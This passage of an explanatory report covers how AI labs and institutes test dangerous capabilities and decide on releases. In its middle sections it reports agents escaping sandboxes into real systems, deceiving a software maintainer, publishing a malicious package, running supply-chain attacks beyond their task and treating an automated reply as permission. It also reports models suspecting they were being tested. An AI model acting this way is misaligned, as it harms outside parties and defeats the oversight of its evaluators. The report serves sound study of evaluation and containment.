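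Most of the trials also recruited novices. A trained biologist would notice many of the wrong answers that misled the novices, and might get more from the same model, but would also need less help. Trials with novices can't show which effect is stronger. Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so its newer assessments test whether a model could speed up or replace expert researchers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's reasoning about chemical and biological risk, urges the company to expand its evaluations with human participants.

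Participants have had little time to learn to use the models. Those in the laboratory trial had four hours of training beforehand, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. Using the models more might not have helped, since heavy users did no better than light users on the cell task. Someone who practised for months might still learn to ask better questions and catch more mistakes. A trial that measures the average gain would also miss a large gain for a few unusually capable people, who may be the ones to worry about.

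Results also arrive late. The laboratory trial began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, two months before the system card for Mythos Preview. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a score on one benchmark, and each β, estimated from earlier trials, shows how strongly that score predicts uplift. Developers would then run a human trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift crossed a set limit. There is currently too little data to estimate the β values reliably. The review lists nine evaluations, four of them without a sample size and only one with public data. Many of the benchmarks are also saturated. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models score close to perfectly on most public multiple-choice tests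 of this kind.

### What experts can judge

Expert probing is much faster than a trial, and experts notice things that a marking scheme may omit. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that practitioners rarely write down, such as recognizing from small visual signs that a reaction is ready. A specialist who reads a model's instructions can tell when such a detail is missing, or when a beginner would fail at a step described as easy. Trials also need specialists to choose the tasks and decide which mistakes are critical.

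However, experts can't observe what a person would have achieved without the model. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked a bioengineering and biosecurity expert to question the model over two days. The expert concluded that it was unlikely to give other experts a seriously concerning amount of help. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued from examples that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The two judgements concern different users, so both could be right. Neither had a control group, so readers can't tell how much the same users would have managed with a search engine.

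Experts also tend to misjudge this baseline. Before the laboratory results came in, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) estimated that models would more than double the share of participants who completed the core tasks, from 12% with the internet alone to 27%. Both estimates were too high. The researchers had also expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it.

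Anthropic was similarly surprised by a small laboratory pilot in 2024. It gave eight people basic tasks; some had Claude and others had only the internet. Both groups did unexpectedly well, and Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. The pilot was far too small, and its tasks too easy, to measure Claude's effect, but the results gave Anthropic a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge was as large an obstacle as many experts had claimed.

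## Testing dangerous capabilities without causing harm

Evaluators use substitute tests to find out whether a model can help someone make a virus or break into a company, because the surest test, letting it try, could cause real harm. The more closely a substitute resembles the real harm, the more evaluators learn from it and the more damage it can do.

In biology, Hong and colleagues used harmless laboratory tasks in place of dangerous ones. Working with more dangerous organisms would make such a trial more informative, but it would also teach participants something they could misuse, and a mistake could infect someone. Evaluators therefore use written questions to cover the most dangerous steps. This carries less risk, but people could still learn from good questions and answers which steps are hard and how to get past them, so evaluators restrict who can see either.

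Tests in computer security can come much closer to a real attack, because a practice network can run the same software as a company's. The risk is that a model with internet access can also reach real targets. Evaluators have often allowed this access because a real attacker would have it too. Yet when UK AISI released software in August 2025 for running tests in sandboxes, or isolated environments, it warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely.

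### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, where AI agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards because it expected the models to stay in a sandbox, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains. The models escaped the sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, which also reached four accounts on other services, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models or datasets on its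 platform, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*.

Early coverage, including in The Indian Express, described two agents that had retrieved answers to the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 security test runs. In each, Claude models broke into real organisations because a partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the organisations learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. A similar fault affected a test that Irregular ran for OpenAI.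 The model had been told that it had no internet access, but the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code.

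The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but the institute acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. These rates can't be compared, because UK AISI's agents had internet access by design and most of Anthropic's presumably had no way to reach the internet. The 8% is also a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would recur under the same conditions, because the ten runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That explains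 only part of the behaviour, since some agents with adequate instructions did the same.

UK AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. But that access also let the institute see, for the first time, an agent try to manipulate real people without being told to. It could not have observed this on a closed network with no people on it.

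### What the testers changed

After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest security evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and network controls would limit what an agent could reach. New real-time monitoring would be able to block an agent's actions, whereas the July alert had come from general security software after the fact. Test designers would also assume that a capable model might go beyond its instructions, and would check that each task could be solved in the intended way.

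The institute announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. It described the changes as the first phase of continuing work. In August it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR.

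Anthropic had resumed outside security testing of unreleased models by 31 August, after a pause of several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes Anthropic's new classifier, which looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It also uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own sandboxes, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes. Business Standard reports that these agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few connections OpenAI had kept after the Hugging Face breach for purposes such as logging. The agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access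 for frontier model training*. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults, which a developer that simply trusted its sandbox would not have known about.

The 499 signatories of an open letter reported in October, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want organisations to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet by default. They also propose an international body to set containment standards, and public reporting of containment failures. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts full physical separation is worthwhile, because research teams would have to work at the data centres. His objection applies mainly to training, since a single evaluation needs far fewer machines, though these often need a connection to the developer's computers, where the model runs.

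### What a test loses without the internet

An agent without internet access can't download a missing tool or look up how an unfamiliar program works, so it may fail at a task that an attacker using the same model would complete. Evaluators can supply the tools in advance. OpenAI has also built what it calls an "offline world", a large store of saved web pages for its models to use. Saved pages can replace a manual, but evaluators can't use them to test how a model would deal with a person who replies.

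UK AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, shows that evaluators can still measure a lot offline. Its simulated company network has stronger defences than the institute's 32-step range and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the same calculation as for a clean run of harmful prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%.

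The two newer models' successes show that they can defeat this network, since an attacker with internet access would have at least the same resources. Sol's failures are less informative because it might have done better with access to outside information.

Other features made Zero Energy easier than a real target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including the lack of a security team to respond and a Windows protection that the institute had to turn off. A configuration error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than intended. Nobody has measured how much these advantages helped the models or how much the lack of internet access hindered them, so evaluators can't assume that the two cancel out. The configuration error exposed only a simulated network because the internet was off, whereas a connection left open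 by mistake in July had exposed real companies. UK AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models starting both inside and outside the network.

### Simulating the internet

To study behaviour like that in its July incident without endangering anyone, UK AISI simulated the outside world too. In results published on 28 September, it reported how often models given a security task carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and every one of them was simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs with a completed attack:

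| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The institute had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks, so the figures don't predict how often the public product would carry them out.

A simulation also lets evaluators change one condition and rerun the test, which would be reckless on the live internet. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the behaviour. Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

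The main weakness of the test is evaluation awareness, since Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The institute concluded only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Testing with live access might not have resolved this uncertainty, because even after the July incident UK AISI could not be certain when the agents had understood that their actions were real.

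The institute's simulation for assessing Astra drew on earlier incidents, so it can miss new kinds of failure, just as a test made from a red-team finding can. UK AISI calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

Ava Callegari, as summarised by Diario TI, proposes testing in stages. Evaluators would begin with simulated networks, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted targets and human approval. This would reduce the danger considerably, but it would also make a surprise like the one in July harder to observe, because the list could include only targets someone had thought of.

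### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Publishing a dangerous finding in detail can help attackers, but withholding the details prevents outsiders from checking it. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

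Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the affected systems, and both companies plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. But readers can't verify the assurance about the threat or tell how much of the work the models did. The announcement also gives attackers a reason to look for the same weaknesses.

When an evaluator does not publish its research, outsiders may not know whether safety is the reason. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the US government's testing centre, formerly CAISI, had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. Some critics worried that the centre's closer ties to the White House could lead it to change or soften its findings. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

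One partial solution is to keep test questions private. Many evaluators already do this to prevent contamination, and it also keeps attackers from getting a list of the hard steps. But fewer people can then find mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. A secret set of biology questions might contain just as many faults, and outsiders could not judge the whole set from a few harmless examples.

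Developers can instead show sensitive material to vetted reviewers. In 2025, AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. These reviewers can check claims that others cannot, but the public has to trust them, and they may not be free to explain their conclusions. A review also doesn't amount to approval. UK AISI said in 2024 that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

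A redacted report leaves out only the dangerous details. Before describing its July incident, UK AISI notified GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. The institute then published the number of runs, the models involved and the mistakes in its own set-up. Such details help readers judge the evidence but give an attacker little help, so evaluators seldom have a safety reason to withhold them. Anthropic's 2023 account of its biology red teaming gave readers much less information and did not name the worrying areas.

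A commentary in SC Media argues that evaluators should also record each test's software version and configuration, and who approved it. If they later find a fault, they can then tell customers which results it affected without disclosing the tasks.

Redaction works only if readers can't reconstruct what is missing, and AI may help them do so. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, such as a scientific paper. If they can, restricting access to a tool would offer less protection once its makers have described how it works. Evaluators would also have to leave out more when they write about dangerous tools.

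## How test results decide whether a model is released

Someone at the company has to decide what a test score means and what to do about it, because the score alone doesn't determine whether a model is released. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a framework for these decisions, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. In its framework, each company sets its capability thresholds in advance.

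### From a threshold to a verdict at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, by which the company means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
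| Computer security | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for months |

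For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI considers how much a model helps people compared with the tools they had in 2021. Today's tools include earlier AI models, so if OpenAI used them as the baseline, each new model might seem to add little.

OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run on every important release. Before each test, staff choose a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it the best tools available, and still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.

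If the scores stay below the chosen levels, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as expert red teaming, a laboratory study or tests by an outside organisation. The group then judges all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

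An early-warning test should miss as few dangerous models as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, because experts can correct a false alarm but may never examine a model that scored too low. If 10 of 100 models have a dangerous ability, a test with a high cutoff might flag seven of them and five harmless models. With a lower cutoff, it might flag nine of them and 27 harmless models. The lower cutoff triples the experts' work, from 12 models to 36, but misses one dangerous model instead of three.

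A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release, and OpenAI must protect it from theft. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out those development safeguards, and it promised to halt development of any model at that level until it had.

### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold buffer in scale, intended to give warning while a model was still well short of a threshold. Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model make several attempts (Anthropic, 2026).

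Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. That month's rewrite dropped this unconditional promise. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

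Its reason is that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This could well happen, but any developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause. OpenAI's framework has a similar but narrower exception. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

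Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable", meaning they have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic would have to match their protections before going ahead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but this leaves the choice to the company.

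The rewrite also replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that sets out its evidence and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated officer approve it. If the report's argument depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and an independent trust must approve it too.

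Anthropic has changed two of its thresholds since then. The one for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could significantly help attackers. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop such weapons. Anthropic says the new wording follows the threat more closely. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and assumes that a lack of top specialists is the only obstacle that counts. Anthropic made the change as its models grew more capable, so a later finding that a model has not crossed the threshold is less reassuring than the same finding under the earlier wording.

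### What the conclusions in a system card rest on

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a verdict can depend heavily on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people with basic training produce known biological weapons, but not able to replace the experts needed to develop new ones. Its results across the biology evaluations differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher of these two thresholds. The scores showed that the models were similar, but specialists had to judge which weaknesses would stop an attacker.

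Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work, and it is reasonable when the earlier verdict was sound. Anthropic also did this in July, when it noted that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. But small differences accumulate. If each of ten successive models were 5% more capable than the last, the tenth would be 63% more capable than the model that came before the series, although no single comparison would have looked alarming. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports partly address this problem, because they assess the absolute level of risk.

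Anthropic had experts work on demanding biological projects with Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

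The model seems to save experts a great deal of time, but the plans they produce with it remain impractical. Anthropic gave more weight to the impractical plans, which fits a threshold about replacing experts. The time saved is also weaker evidence, because it is estimated by graders and participants, and experts in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues misjudged what people could do unaided. thezvi agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic has never said what result would have changed it.

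In computer security, Anthropic relies mainly on scores. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every security test in the card, and Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for computer security, so the scores can't trigger a set response. Anthropic uses them to help decide how strict to make the safeguards.

One of these tests measures how many of 1,829 previously published software flaws a model can find. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but contamination may have raised both scores, and the test is close to its ceiling. A Mozilla engineer reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results when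 searching for flaws in the Firefox browser. This evidence comes from real work, though an Anthropic partner reported it.

To assess a model's AI research capability, Anthropic asks whether the model could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In September, it concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of that pace. Outside testing supported these conclusions.

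According to thezvi, the outside evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR published its assessment on 5 November, going by the link in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). Anthropic released the two models on 9 November, having judged that they did not cross the threshold. thezvi considers that judgement unjustified.

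The estimate does not contradict Anthropic directly. It concerns a newer internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. The threshold also measures something different. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up progress, and s the speed that progress would have without AI's help, relative to its earlier pace. The second test for the threshold then requires roughly

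g × s ≥ 2

If progress without AI would continue at its old pace, s is 1 and METR's central estimate gives 1.9, just short of the threshold. If it would have slowed to 60% of that pace, even a threefold speed-up gives only 1.8. Anthropic confirmed in July that a speed-up that only offsets a slowdown does not count, because progress need not accelerate further. This definition of runaway progress is defensible, but it means that AI could account for most AI progress before the company considers the threshold crossed.

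Anthropic's framework has no rule for settling a disagreement between an outside estimate and an internal one. The chief executive and the responsible officer decide. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic also combined several kinds of evidence to judge the risk from the model's own behaviour. It tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping a deliberately weak sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to trust. Anthropic rated the risk as low after also considering its monitoring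 of training, its records of internal use, outside tests and studies of the model's internal activity.

### Why the inability argument weakened

For several years, developers could justify releasing a model by showing that it was not capable of serious harm. Under this inability argument, a model that fails a certain test can't do a dangerous task, because any model that could do the task would pass. The argument works only if every dangerous model would pass the test and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. Developers can no longer use it once their models pass the test.

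Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how quickly models were catching up with human experts. LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, predicted that inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, would fail within a year.

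In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI still argued that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and computer security. It added that it was close to building systems that would be. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It did this as a precaution, without definitive proof that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

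A precaution of this kind makes sense even when the danger is unlikely. Let q be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, L the harm that would follow from releasing such a model without safeguards, e the share of that harm which safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile if

q × e × L > C

If the harm would be a thousand times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, they are worth having whenever q, the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, is above 0.2%. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the inequality shows why a company might add safeguards even if it thinks the model probably lacks the ability. A precautionary classification is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do.

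OpenAI took the same step in computer security on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. This was its first launch treated as High in that area, again as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out abilities at the next level up, Critical, in Astra, which was still unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

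On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in computer security, and it began releasing the model two days later. That finding would have counted decisively against release under the inability argument, but OpenAI relied on protections instead. It had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full security abilities. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with attacks.

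### When the case rests on safeguards

Once a company stops claiming that a model is incapable of serious harm, it has to show that people can't easily use the model to cause such harm. According to OpenAI, the company could claim that the model's refusals are too robust for malicious users to get around, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does much damage, or that only users it trusts have access. Testers can check the first claim by looking for jailbreaks and the second by seeing how long an attack goes unnoticed, so red teaming then tests the safeguards as well as searching for unknown abilities.

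A developer can also release the same model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations generally have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request about biology or computer security, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic has tried to reduce the inconvenience to legitimate users. In early testing, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust. Red teamers have to test whether they are, because a filter that blocks fewer requests could also miss more harmful ones.

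Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 shows how much a company may rely on outer safeguards. When tested as a computer agent without the extra protections that Anthropic adds for the public, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released it with filters about as robust as those of Fable 5.1. It temporarily set the filters to block more than usual, as a margin against jailbreaks, and reported no evidence of the most severe kind of jailbreak.

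Several layers of protection are stronger than one only if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each stop 90% of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. But if a single trick always defeats two of the layers, one in 100 attacks that use it gets through. Testers who study each layer separately will miss this, so they also need to attack the whole system. Even then, whether they find a jailbreak depends on their skill and time, as the tests of Astra by four private firms showed.

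OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group decides what is sufficient. The framework does not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that without a stated level of assurance the framework is a weak commitment. The criticism is fair, although a numerical level would be hard to defend when nobody can estimate how often skilled attackers will succeed.

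OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. This seems to be why OpenAI shelved it. An ability threshold can't explain the decision, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level.

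OpenAI is now moving to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an agent will not damage outside systems. It then lists the ways the claim could be false and gives evidence against each. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports already have some of these parts, since staff must list the ways severe harm could happen, match safeguards to each and estimate the remaining risk.

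A safety case shows which evidence supports each step of its argument and what would fail if that evidence were wrong, whereas a reader has to guess this from a list of test scores. But a safety case can still be wrong if it leaves out a possible failure. If OpenAI had written one for its July security test and assumed that the sandbox would hold, the case would have reached a false conclusion through valid reasoning.

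Evidence about the safety of the most capable models is also still limited. Transformer reported that Redwood Research was developing one approach, which assumes that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards. Human testers devise strategies for the model, and if it can carry one out successfully, the safeguards need improvement. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote in August 2024 that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. Developers now have such models and are trying to build safety cases for them anyway.

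### Who checks the developers

The main objection to this process is that the company with the most to gain from a release writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and interprets the results. Even honest staff under pressure to release may stop looking for a dangerous ability sooner than a sceptic would, or accept a convenient explanation for a worrying score. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company made a good decision or was lucky. thezvi describes Anthropic's verdicts as "ultimately a function of vibes", but adds that they are usually good decisions.

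Testing in-house lets companies find weaknesses during training, when problems are easier to fix, and examine unreleased versions that they would hesitate to send elsewhere. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. But three outside groups, UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

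OpenAI promises outside tests of a model's abilities only if it decides they are warranted and they are "available and feasible". Anthropic has stricter rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on AI developers for their income. They see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company freely but must keep its confidential information secret.

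Anthropic must hold such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers would need to assess the risk, though the independent trust can also ask for one. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed it, and that judgment determines whether the review is compulsory and whether the company's promises to delay apply. METR's estimate of 1.9 matters because a finding just above the threshold would trigger the strictest obligations that Anthropic still has.

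Embedded evaluators would work inside a company instead of receiving a finished model or report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too. The commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish. METR's November assessment of research inside Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders can learn when they have access to more than a public model.

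On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a company can miss an audit or ignore its findings without breaking the law. Illinois has an audit law, which does not depend on companies agreeing to it.

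Anthropic plans to commission an audit about once a year to check whether it followed its own policy. The auditor could confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report on time without assessing whether the model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. Its chief executive and responsible officer still decide whether the arguments for its own models are good enough.
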